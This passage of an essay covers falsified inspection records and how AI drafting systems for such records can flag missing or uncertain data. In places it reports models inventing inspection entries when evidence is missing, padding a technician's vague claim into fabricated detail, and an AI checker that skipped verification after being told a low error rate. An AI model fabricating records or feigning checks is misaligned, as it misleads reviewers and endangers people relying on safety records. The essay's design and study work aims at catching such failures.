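PG&E conceded that some of the up to 135,137 missing late tickets were deliberate falsifications, but nobody established how many. A fault in its software also stopped timing a ticket when someone opened it, even if nobody had marked the lines or agreed on a later date with the excavator. An auditor who sees a false "on time" entry can't tell from it whether an employee lied or the software was wrong, and the same will be true of false entries in AI drafts.

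The California Public Utilities Commission's *Investigative Report into the Operations and Practices of Pacific Gas & Electric* (2018) found that PG&E had too few people to mark the lines, a goal of "zero late tickets", and incentive pay for supervisors that was related to late tickets. Under these pressures, some employees made false notes so that tickets would not count as late. In November 2012, a supervisor warned that staff were apparently ticking a box for contact with the excavator when they had failed to reach anyone.

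NBC Bay Area reported that the director of the marking programme denied pressing workers to report zero late tickets, but said he had set "clear expectations" that they meet the deadline. Both statements could be true, because a deadline that staff can't meet creates pressure even if no manager asks for a false entry.

The false records then helped to prolong the staff shortage. In October 2012, a manager wrote that the official measure showed 99.2% of tickets on time, while supervisors put the figure closer to 60%. The false counts made the programme appear to need no more people, and Commission staff believed that accurate counts would have let PG&E make better staffing decisions.

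### What AI changes

People could fake photographs before image generators existed. Investigations into manipulated pictures of sidewalks followed complaints in December 2016, and Detroit then suspended two demolition contractors. ClickOnDetroit's *Contractors allegedly submitted altered sidewalk photos in Detroit demolitions* shows one contractor's photograph next to one that a field liaison took.

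Florida state officials alleged that a home inspector had reused photographs as evidence that houses had storm protection. Insurance Journal's *Florida Home Inspector Used Stock Photos 200 Times, Defrauding Citizens, DFS Says* (2024) reports that the insurer spent $38,000 reinspecting every property, which is about $190 per home if the 200 uses were for 200 different homes. The insurer also had to refund about $7,000 to owners whose houses had protection that the photographs didn't show.

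AI has made it much cheaper to fake a picture, while a reinspection costs about as much as before. The closest confirmed case to a fake inspection photograph was in Leeds, England, where a landlord used an AI-generated image as evidence that his illegally sublet properties had smoke detectors. Council inspectors discovered the deception, and a court convicted and fined him, according to OECD's *Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants* (2026).

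Two other cases involve public officials. OECD's *Jakarta Officials Sanctioned for Using AI-Generated Photos to Falsify Public Complaint Responses* (2026) describes disciplinary action against officials who used generated photographs to show that they had dealt with illegal parking. (Both OECD summaries are AI-generated.) ThePrint reported that the municipal corporation in Gurugram, India, dismissed an assistant sanitation inspector over AI-generated photographs that showed an illegal dump as clean. The fake was discovered after someone complained about the rubbish, which was still there.

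No confirmed case from a power plant, pipeline, railway, bridge or aircraft seems to be public. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people outside the operator will ever look at a valve inside a plant, whereas residents can see rubbish and complain about it.

An August 2026 US ruling is less clear evidence about AI than its coverage suggests. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over government contracts, was considering a $4.23 million claim by the construction management company Venergy against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that the department alleged someone at Venergy had used electronic white boxes to cover parts of financial statements from three years. The department's expert had struggled to reconcile the statements with information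 already on hand.

The board found that the company may have used the AI tool Grok, but the evidence for this was weak. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who favoured Grok would have had access to the chief executive's Adobe Acrobat account, but did not know whether that person had altered anything. Covering text with a white box also doesn't require AI. The board dismissed the claim as a sanction for submitting altered documents, but the case leaves open whether AI produced the alterations.

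Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Nextgov/FCW that detecting AI-driven fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something so bad that a person notices. In most of the cases above, though, somebody visited the site or had other information to compare, and those checks still work however convincing the picture is. Checks that look for repetition are less reliable. The Metro entries stood out because the wording and measurements never changed. A drafting system can put the same old measurements into new sentences every month, even if nobody intends to deceive.

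Drafting systems could also turn a small lie into a detailed one. Suppose a technician dictates "all ten valves fine" without leaving the van. A system that defers to the technician and fills gaps might write ten entries describing clean stems and freely turning handwheels. Readers tend to take such detail as a sign that somebody inspected the valves. A faithful draft would have one line, "Filer's assessment of all ten valves: fine. No individual observations", so a reviewer could see at once how little evidence there was.

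AI could also remove one reason for false records, the time it takes to enter defects. A Metro inspector who found more than 180 red conditions in a single inspection needed three days to enter them in the defect database, while a colleague who wrote "no change" could go home. If dictation and a good drafting system cut those three days to an hour, inspectors would have much less reason to leave defects out. But this would not help an inspector who is assigned more switches than he can reach, and a manager who sees the paperwork shrink may assign him even more.

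## How a drafting system should show what it does not know

A record should show why an entry is missing or doubtful. In the pipe case, nobody measured point B because a support was in the way. Leaving that box empty or writing "N/A" fabricates nothing, but the engineer who reads the record can't tell whether to send someone back with a ladder, phone the inspector or recheck a photograph.

### Six reasons for a missing or doubtful entry

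| Status | Invented example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Not inspected | The shift ended before the inspector got to point C | Another visit |
| Not accessible | A support blocks point B | Another visit with different equipment |
| Inspected, not recorded | "Did point D as well", with no reading | Asking the inspector, soon |
| Illegible | A smudged digit in a handwritten note | Asking the inspector, or a better scan |
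| Sources in conflict | The dictation gives 6.8 mm, the photographed display 6.3 mm | Replaying the recording, or a new measurement |
| Model unsure | The needle could be at 6.4 or 6.6 bar | A person looking at the photograph |

If three inspectors in a row can't reach a point, the operator may have to move the support, but if all three skip it, they may have too much work, as the Metro inspectors did. A better model may read the needle correctly, but it can't supply a reading that nobody took.

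Bridge inspectors already record part of this distinction. US federal regulations (eCFR) require bridge files to identify underwater parts that inspectors can't examine by wading and probing during a routine inspection. The California transport department's *SM&I Inspection Procedures* (Caltrans, 2016) also require reports to list which submerged parts inspectors examined and whether they did so by sight, probing or diving.

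For health records, the standards organisation HL7 publishes a fuller set of codes for missing values, in which "asked but unknown", "not asked" and "temporarily unknown" all come under a general code, "unknown". Inspection forms need a general option too. If the dictation never mentions point C, a drafting system can't determine whether the inspector skipped it or forgot to report it, so it should enter "unknown" until someone asks the inspector.

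With these options, the entry for point B could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Wall thickness, point B |
| Value (mm) | – |
| Status (choose one) | ☐ Measured ☐ Not inspected ☒ NOT ACCESSIBLE ☐ Inspected, not recorded ☐ Illegible ☐ Sources in conflict ☐ Model unsure ☐ Unknown, filer not yet asked |
| Reason | "there's a support in the way" |
| Source | Dictation |

The form should accept a value only if the status is "measured". When two sources conflict or the model's reading is uncertain, the system should list the possible readings under "reason" so that no other program mistakes one of them for the thickness.

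Letting the model report missing evidence isn't enough, because the open-weight models in Usman's tests invented entries even when the form gave them that option. The software could keep each value box closed until the model quotes the passage that contains the value, and enter "unknown" if there is no such passage.

### What a confidence score should mean

"Model unsure" is the hardest status to assign, because it requires an estimate of how likely the entry is to be wrong. Such estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the entries given 90% confidence are right. Suppose a system gives 95% confidence to each of 200 readings. The operator would expect 10 errors. If there are 30, only 85% of the readings are right, and the system is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

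Researchers use three related measures:

- calibration gap = average confidence − share of entries that are right
- calibration error = the size of that gap within each band of confidence, averaged over all entries
- Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right entry and 0 for a wrong one

The calibration gap can hide large errors. A system might read 100 dials with 90% confidence and get 60 right, then read 100 printed labels with 70% confidence and get all of them right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so the gap is zero. But the calibration error is 30 points, because confidence is 30 points too high for the dials and 30 points too low for the labels. Anyone who trusts the dial readings will be wrong four times in ten. An operator should therefore measure calibration separately for each kind of evidence.

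The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. A wrong entry with 95% confidence scores 0.90, and one with 60% confidence scores 0.36. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

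Only someone who had been there could answer some of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually reported 25% confidence on these. This is encouraging for cases like point B, where the lack of evidence is obvious. A blurred dial is harder because the model has something to read and may not detect a misreading.

### Where the score can come from

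The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence. Its reply is generated text like any other, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often claims made with that confidence are right. The confidence stated by small models is especially uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

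A model may contain a better signal of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Reading that signal requires access to the model's internal workings, which an operator that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

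A model's confidence in an answer also depends on how the question is put. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers, either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Presenting the draft entry as someone else's is therefore an easy improvement. But if the entry seems to come from the inspector, deference might raise confidence again, so an operator should test the wording.

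A second source is the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote the entry. The usual score is the average of their logarithms:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose the tokens in "6.8" have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.60. The score corresponds to their geometric mean, 0.83, which hides the doubt about the last digit. For measurements, the lowest probability (0.60) is more useful. The software must also save the probabilities before it blocks any answers. Otherwise the false "satisfactory" in the required-box example would score 80% instead of 8% and look fairly safe.

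Another method is to draft the entry several times and count how often the drafts agree:

agreement = drafts with the most common value ÷ all drafts

If four of five drafts give 6.8 mm and one gives 6.3 mm, agreement is 80%. Measuring agreement detects uncertainty, but *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that it misses errors that a model repeats confidently every time. Smoothing could easily be one of these errors, because all five drafts may give 7.8 mm if that is the value the model expects.

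A different model, or a different way of reading the evidence, is more likely to expose such an error. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared the options on 267 fields from business invoices, about 27% of which GPT-4o had misread. The last column gives the probability that a right entry scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the score | Cost | Right entry scores higher |
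|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | A few extra words of output | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | Almost nothing, if the vendor supplies it | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five drafts | Five calls to the model per field | 0.744 |
| Two different readings, token probabilities and document quality | Two calls per document, text-recognition software and a trained classifier | 0.928 |

In the combined method, one prompt asks for each field by name and the other asks the model to list any relevant values it finds. The first tends to produce invented values for absent fields, while the second tends to miss inconspicuous values, so a value that appears only in response to the first is suspect. Measures of document legibility alone scored higher (0.896) than a classifier trained on token probabilities (0.880), probably because a model can assign high probability to its transcription of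 a smudge. For inspection photographs, blur and glare may similarly be better warnings than the model's own confidence measures.

This was a small test by a company author with one old model. Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy after setting aside the least certain 20% of fields, which can't be right. If 27% of the fields are wrong, removing 20% leaves at least 7% of the original total wrong, so accuracy can't exceed about 92%. The figure may describe only the highest-scoring fields.

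Two separate models can also share a bias. The models that counted parts in altered pictures tended to give the usual number, so a second model might well confirm the first one's mistake.

### Thresholds with a stated error rate

None of these scores comes with a guarantee about how often accepted entries will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* adds one by comparing the model's answers with known answers. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to sort the scores of n test cases from best to worst and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the allowed failure rate.

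In a hypothetical example, an operator photographs 99 pressure gauges, has people read them, and records how far off the model was on each. With α = 10%, the range is set by the error at position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, counting from the smallest. If that error is 0.3 bar, a new reading of 6.6 bar becomes "6.3 to 6.9 bar". Ranges made this way contain the true reading at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the new photographs resemble the test ones. The method requires 99 careful human readings, but no extra calls to the model afterwards.

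For free text, the usual procedure splits a draft into individual claims, scores each one and removes those that are too uncertain, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In an inspection record, this would omit doubtful findings, so a drafting system should use the same threshold to flag uncertain claims instead of removing them.

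Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied a related rule for form fields. The software accepts every entry above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. It uses the lowest threshold for which

(1 + wrong entries accepted) ÷ (1 + all entries accepted) ≤ allowed error rate

Suppose the allowed error rate is 5%. In the test data, 199 entries score at least 0.9, and 9 of them are wrong. Adding one to both counts gives an error rate of 10/200 = 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 admits 399 entries with 27 errors, and the same calculation gives 28/400 = 7%, which is too high, so the threshold stays at 0.9.

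Gurram tested the method on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Automatic scoring marked only 49% of the fields as correct. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the method accepted 32% of the fields, and 9.6% of those were wrong. But the method controls only the average error rate, and the rate exceeded 10% in almost half of the 40 ways Gurram divided the receipts into test and trial sets. A stricter method, which gives 90% confidence of staying within the limit, accepted 6% of fields on average and often none.

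Part of the problem is that errors cluster. A badly printed receipt spoils many fields at once, so the fields held about half as much information as the same number of independent ones. Inspection records would have the same weakness, since one noisy recording or one wrongly set gauge can affect every entry from a job. An operator should count jobs rather than entries when deciding whether its test is large enough.

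Results in practice may be better than these figures. Three people rechecked 149 accepted fields and found only 2 wrong. The automatic scoring had counted some correct fields as errors, which made the threshold stricter than necessary.

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail on the cases that matter most. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that such a guarantee can be too cautious on easy cases and not cautious enough on hard ones. If 95% of a plant's gauges have digital displays and the rest have dials, a model could misread every dial and still keep its overall error rate near 5%. The operator therefore needs a separate threshold for dials, with enough test photographs of them to support it.

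### Putting uncertainty into words

Language models are poor at choosing phrases such as "fairly certain", which a reviewer might find easier to use than "0.83". In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave each of nine models 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood. For each estimate, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

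The best model, GPT-5.4, always chose the same phrases for the same input. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching likelihood phrases to the numbers, but only 0.37 for certainty phrases, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling certainty phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were close together or widely spread. Giving them the summary statistics didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing words rather than in calculating.

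The size of the failure depends on the scoring. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates. The score is also lower for models that leave phrases unused, and most of the nine models were small. Still, the pattern suggests that running a drafting system twice is a poor test of it, because a system that writes "somewhat certain" beside every dial reading will pass perfectly. It is safer to have ordinary software translate a measured score into a fixed phrase and show the number next to it.

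### When to flag an entry

Flagging everything that is slightly uncertain would leave reviewers checking almost the whole record. Suppose an entry has a probability *p* of being wrong, an undetected error would cost *M*, and a check costs *C*. Leaving the entry alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. If a check would find any error, a flag is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *M*

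If checks find only a share *d* of the errors, the left side becomes *p* × *d* × *M*. If a perfect check costs $10, these would be the thresholds for some invented entries.

| Entry | Cost of a missed error | Flag if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling of the gauge maker's name | $20 | 50% |
| Serial number of a replaced part | $1,000 | 1% |
| Wall thickness of a pipe carrying flammable gas | $100,000 | 0.01% |

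The threshold therefore depends on how severe an error would be. A score of 98% would be good enough for the name but far too low for the pipe. In practice, no score could be high enough for the pipe. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 independent test entries with no errors. Until the operator has those results, a person should check every such reading, however high the model's score.

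The system must judge severity by the equipment, not by the drafted value. A smoothed reading of 7.8 mm looks safely above the 6.0 mm limit, so a system that relied on the draft would relax its threshold just when the error mattered.

Inspectors already rank findings by severity. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Inspection Documentation and the Bridge Record* requires bridge inspectors to phone in items at the two highest priority levels by the day after they find them. An operator could use a ranking like this to set its flagging thresholds.

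The same costs determine how suspicious an AI checker should be. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), detailed accounts of how another model had done its work made AI overseers reject more good answers. When a false alarm counted as much as a missed error, the accounts raised the expected cost from 202 to 300 units. The more suspicious checker was better only if a missed error counted at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. A missed error about the gas pipe is that serious but a missed spelling mistake is not, so no single setting suits the whole form.

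### The burden of false flags

Suppose a plant produces 2,000 entries a day, of which 1% are wrong. Its system flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the good ones:

- real errors flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- good entries flagged: 1,980 × 0.05 = 99
- all flags: 117, of which about 15% are real

At five minutes each, the flags take almost ten hours a day to check. Good entries far outnumber bad ones, so reducing the false-flag rate has a large effect.

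| Good entries flagged | Flags per day | Share that are real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117 | 15% | 9.8 hours |
| 1% | 38 | 48% | 3.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 90% | 1.7 hours |

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to stop taking alarms seriously when most of them are false. If the reviewer starts clicking through the 117 flags and recognises only half of the real errors among them, 9 get corrected and 11 of the 20 stay in the record. A less sensitive system that caught 70% of errors and flagged 1% of good entries would produce about 34 flags. A reviewer who checked all of them properly would correct 14 errors and leave 6, so the system that detects fewer errors could produce the better record.

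Real systems can have far worse ratios than this. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a tool that classifies defects in photographs of steel and drafts a report. The tool sent a case to a person if the classifier's confidence was below 0.90 or its two most likely answers scored within 0.10 of each other. It decided only 33 of 270 test images automatically, all correctly, and sent the other 237 to review, although the classifier had misclassified just two of them. These limits were fixed in advance. Tuning them on a few hundred images from the operator's own site would probably have given better ones.

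*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers and students, failed about 140,000 responses in six months. A second model disagreed with 94% of those verdicts, but it could also be wrong, so this isn't an exact false-flag rate. In one case, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the responses were no worse. An operator should therefore recheck its thresholds whenever the underlying model changes.

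The company reduced the number of flags by choosing a suitable model for each kind of error, relaxing the instructions, and often requiring several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. On 2,482 artificial test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges still caught all 570 examples of severe failures.

I would copy only part of this for inspection records. Those 570 examples were deliberately unambiguous, unlike a wall thickness recorded as 7.8 mm instead of 6.8 mm. Some of the relaxed instructions told the judge to pass anything that was a matter of judgement, which would let "minor corrosion" through. Requiring agreement also loses real errors. If each of three runs independently caught 90% of them, only 73% would be caught by all three (0.9³). Rohlfs and colleagues keep the split verdicts in a secondary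 list, which seems a sensible place for doubtful, low-severity entries.

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to such flags over time. *ConceptRM* (2026) states that experts become desensitised to large amounts of poor AI feedback, but does not measure this effect. Rohlfs and colleagues cite research in which product warnings sometimes made people more vigilant. My 50% figure for the tired reviewer is therefore a guess. An operator could replace it with a measured figure by placing known errors among the flags and counting how many the reviewer corrects.

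The evidence on a single session is better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

None of the marks made people significantly more accurate. Shading on words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With scores for each step, people opened a source link in 32% of trials, down from 56%, and searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The participants were members of the public using an older model, and an engineer with the dictation at hand might behave differently. But the result is a good reason for a flag to include a check the reviewer can do, such as "replay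 0:42 to 0:47", instead of only showing a percentage.

### Where the flag should appear

A drafting system should place each flag beside the entry it concerns. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) argues for scoring each field on practical grounds, since a reviewer with only a score for the whole document may have to search more than 20 fields for the error. A general disclaimer such as "AI-generated text may contain errors" is even less useful, because it applies equally to the gauge maker's name and the wall thickness and is the same whether the record is accurate or full of errors.

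Flags on some entries can make readers too confident in the others. *SpanUQ* notes that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. The form should therefore distinguish "checked by a person" from "no flag raised", and avoid green ticks for entries that merely have no flag.

The flag also has to stay with the record when it moves to another system. If the flag exists only as red shading, it will disappear when someone exports the record to a spreadsheet. If a numeric column contains "NOT ACCESSIBLE", the import may turn it into a blank or even a zero. Storing the status in its own field, as in the form for point B, avoids both problems, provided the receiving database has a matching field. An operator can test this by exporting a record with one entry of each status and importing it again.

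Hedges are often lost when a record is summarized, so a summary should state how many points were planned, measured and flagged, for example "1 of 2 points measured, within limit; point B not accessible". "All measured points within limits" is also true of this pipe, but most readers would assume it covers point B, which was not measured. Ordinary software can fill in the counts from the status fields, so the language model cannot leave them out.

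### Do flags shift the blame to the reviewer?

A reviewer might reasonably object that a flag mainly protects the operator and the software vendor. If a pipe leaks, anyone can see that the system flagged the reading and the reviewer approved it anyway.

Experiments with mock jurors support this worry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test in which more than 1,300 people judged invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, a radiologist had missed a patient's brain bleed. Participants sided with the patient 56% of the time when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

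A reviewer who faces 99 false flags a day has good reason to resent them. The easiest defence against blame is to send every flagged reading back for measurement, which gives inspectors more work and may delay more urgent jobs. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher, says the same incentive in medicine leads doctors to avoid disagreeing with AI, so patients undergo extra tests.

How the operator organises the review can change the outcome. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged the same kind of case. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, while 53% faulted one who looked both before and after. For the most severe entries, a reviewer could likewise read the evidence before seeing the flags, then record a short reason for any flag they dismiss, such as "replayed audio,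 clearly 6.8".

Telling jurors how often the AI's negative results are wrong also helped. Brown University reports that, in the case where both had missed the bleeding, this information reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. An operator should keep its measured false-flag rate with the records, along with the number of flags each reviewer received and the time allowed for them, so that an investigator can see if, for example, someone had an hour to review 117 flags.

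Leaving out the flag wouldn't remove the reviewer's responsibility either. They would still have approved the reading, without knowing that it was doubtful.

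## Checking the draft before it is signed

Some wrong entries will have no flag, so a person or software has to check the whole draft. Software can do part of this work, especially if the drafting system gives the language model few chances to change a finding.

### Letting a program write the numbers

A draft can turn 6.8 mm into 7.8 mm only if the language model writes the digits. A safer design leaves them to an ordinary program:

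1. The program puts each measurement in a table with its unit, its limit and a link to the evidence. The row for point A might read "6.8, mm, minimum 6.0, dictation 0:01 to 0:04".
2. The model receives the table and the dictation, and writes sentences with placeholders, such as "The wall at point A is [thickness A] thick".
3. It labels each sentence with the piece of evidence behind it.
4. The program replaces the placeholder with "6.8 mm".
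5. Fixed rules compare the finished text with the table and the work order. If the text breaks a rule, the system requests a new draft or inserts a standard sentence.

These are some rules for the pipe record.

| Rule | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Every number in the text comes from the table | "About 7 mm" |
| Units agree after conversion | "6.8 inches" |
| "Within limits" appears only if the reading is within its limit | "Within limits" beside 5.8 mm |
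| Every point in the work order has a reading or a reason for having none | No entry for point B |
| Every sentence links to evidence | "Gauge calibrated before use" |

Such rules are much better at checking numbers than words. The phrase "a comfortable 6.8 mm" passes all five rules, although the wall has lost 1.3 mm in three years. "Moisture caused by condensation" would link to the right seconds of the dictation, even though it drops the inspector's "probably".

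The first step also depends on where the number came from. If the inspector dictated it, the program copies whatever the speech recogniser produced, including any errors. A gauge that sends its readings straight to the system avoids these recognition errors.

### Results from systems with similar checks

Several published systems use parts of this design, though none of them writes a complete inspection record.

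In the steel defect tool built by Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, the language model writes a report from a few fields, such as the defect type, severity and recommended decision. It never receives the photograph. A program then compares the report with the fields. If the report contradicts a field, leaves out a required one or adds an unsupported statement, the program replaces the report with a fixed template.

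All 100 reports in a controlled test passed the check. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which invented entries in nearly every one of Usman's trials when evidence was missing, so giving a weak model every field it needs seems to help a lot. But because no report failed, the test doesn't measure how many bad reports the check would stop.

*A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (Malikussaid and Gohar, 2026) applies a similar idea to wind turbine blades. A detector marks each defect in a drone photograph. An ordinary program converts the mark into text that gives the defect's type, its coordinates and which of nine named areas of the picture it is in. A language model then writes the report from this text. The table gives the hallucination rate, roughly the share of incorrect sentences.

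| Setup | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V with only the photograph | 65% |
| Language model with defect types but no coordinates | 49% or 61%, in two versions |
| Defect types and coordinates | 29% |
| The same, using a small model trained on turbine reports | 18% |
| The same, plus the relevant maintenance procedure | 4% |

The paper's summary attributes a 29-point reduction to the coordinates, but its results show 20 or 32 points, depending on the comparison. Any of these would be a large improvement, and it required no training. For statements about a defect's location, the error rate fell from 58% to 14%.

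The reports still depend on the detector, which found 87.5% of the defects on average across four types. A report that omits the defects the detector missed still matches its input. The conversion program also labels the top right of every picture "trailing edge". If a drone photographed the blade from the other side, the program would label the wrong edge every time, and comparing the report with the program's output would not reveal the error.

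Links to evidence have a similar weakness, because a link may lead to a real source that describes different equipment. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara used a language model to draft 47 sections of a safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. Every passage from the roughly 140 source documents carries a record of its document, page, section and time of import, so a reader can trace a sentence in the draft to the paragraph or table row it came from. The record also includes a content hash, a code calculated from the passage that changes if the text is altered.

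The model had to insert a marker wherever the documents lacked information the section required. The first draft contained 201 markers across 28 sections, which gave the team a list of documents to look for. It also contained four critical factual errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The system had retrieved general guidance written for other types of reactor.

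Another check compares the meaning of each sentence with the evidence and flags sentences with a similarity score below 0.30. It is poor at catching the fuel error because sentences that differ only in "highly enriched" and "low-enriched" are very similar. For inspection records, a rule should also reject evidence whose equipment number doesn't match the job. Otherwise, a draft about one pipe could cite last year's reading from a neighbouring pipe.

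A conflict check found three values that differed between chapters, including the reactor's rated power. It can't convert units, so it would also report a conflict between 500 psi and 3.45 MPa, which are the same pressure. The system saves the text both with and without citations, and an operator that files only the version without citations loses the record of where the information came from.

A rule that compares a reading with a limit works only if the limit is correct. In *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, Samsami and Sayed asked three models 70 construction inspection questions based on state and federal documents. Without the documents, 56% to 64% of the answers were factually unacceptable. Supplying the documents raised the average score by 1.31 to 1.66 points on a five-point scale. Selected passages worked almost as well as the full document, which required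 about 35 times as much input.

The documents helped most with project-specific requirements and least with widely published standards, which were probably in the models' training data. A minimum thickness of 6.0 mm for one pipe at one plant is extremely specific, so the program should copy it from the operator's records and never rely on the model to recall it.

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in maintenance, which comes from IBM. The system summarises the condition of equipment from work orders, meter readings and known ways the equipment can fail. A language model classes each item as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". Fixed rules separately assign one of the same three labels, and the system compares the two results.

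The team ran it on about 1,500 items of equipment at 14 sites, and a substantial share were categorized as "Not Enough Data". When the model had only work orders and basic equipment details, adding the rules' criteria to its prompt raised its agreement with the rules from 68% to 89%. An AI judge found support for more than 99% of the statements in every version. The rule check ran in all versions, so the trial can't show how many errors the check stopped. The rules also cover only the overall category, so a draft correctly categorized as "Normal" can still contain a wrong sentence.

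The system writes a summary in 15 to 30 seconds, while practitioners estimated that the same analysis takes 20 to 30 minutes by hand. It can therefore produce at least 40 drafts in the time a person needs for one, all of which someone still has to read.

### What software checks miss

Rules compare the draft with stored evidence, so they can't catch a misheard number or a misread dial that is already in that evidence. In Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's tests, strong image degradation cut the classifier's accuracy to below 40%, and a report naming the wrong defect would still have matched its stored fields.

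Rules also can't recover a finding that nobody captured. Software can prompt for points A and B because the work order lists them, but it can't prompt for moisture at the flange, which the order doesn't list.

A second language model can check wording that fixed rules can't, such as a missing "probably". In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Using two different models is therefore likely to help, although the test didn't count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

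The checker's instructions may contribute to this. One prompt that Fox and colleagues published told the AI checker to go through everything in the medical note that was worded differently from the transcript. A checker that starts from the note won't come across a finding that the note leaves out, so it should start from the dictation. That order also worked better in their tests.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find an omission in an AI-drafted legal document is to redo the work. That is too pessimistic for inspection records, because a reviewer can check the draft item by item against the work order and the dictation, which are both short. But if nobody mentioned moisture at the flange, someone has to go back there to find it.

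AI checkers are also very sensitive to what they are told, as the strict and lenient reviews of scribes' notes by Fox and colleagues showed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested the effect of a drafter's reputation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 short financial briefs, 30% of which contained one wrong figure, and could look up the figures in company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model let no wrong figure through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines of figures in each brief and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. As a result, 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

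Warning the model that the 3% figure was unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. An operator should therefore leave claims about the drafting system's accuracy out of the checker's prompt. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief, so software that forces it to check every line should work better than a warning.

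### Why people approve faulty drafts

*Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a computer's output and ignore information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

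| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

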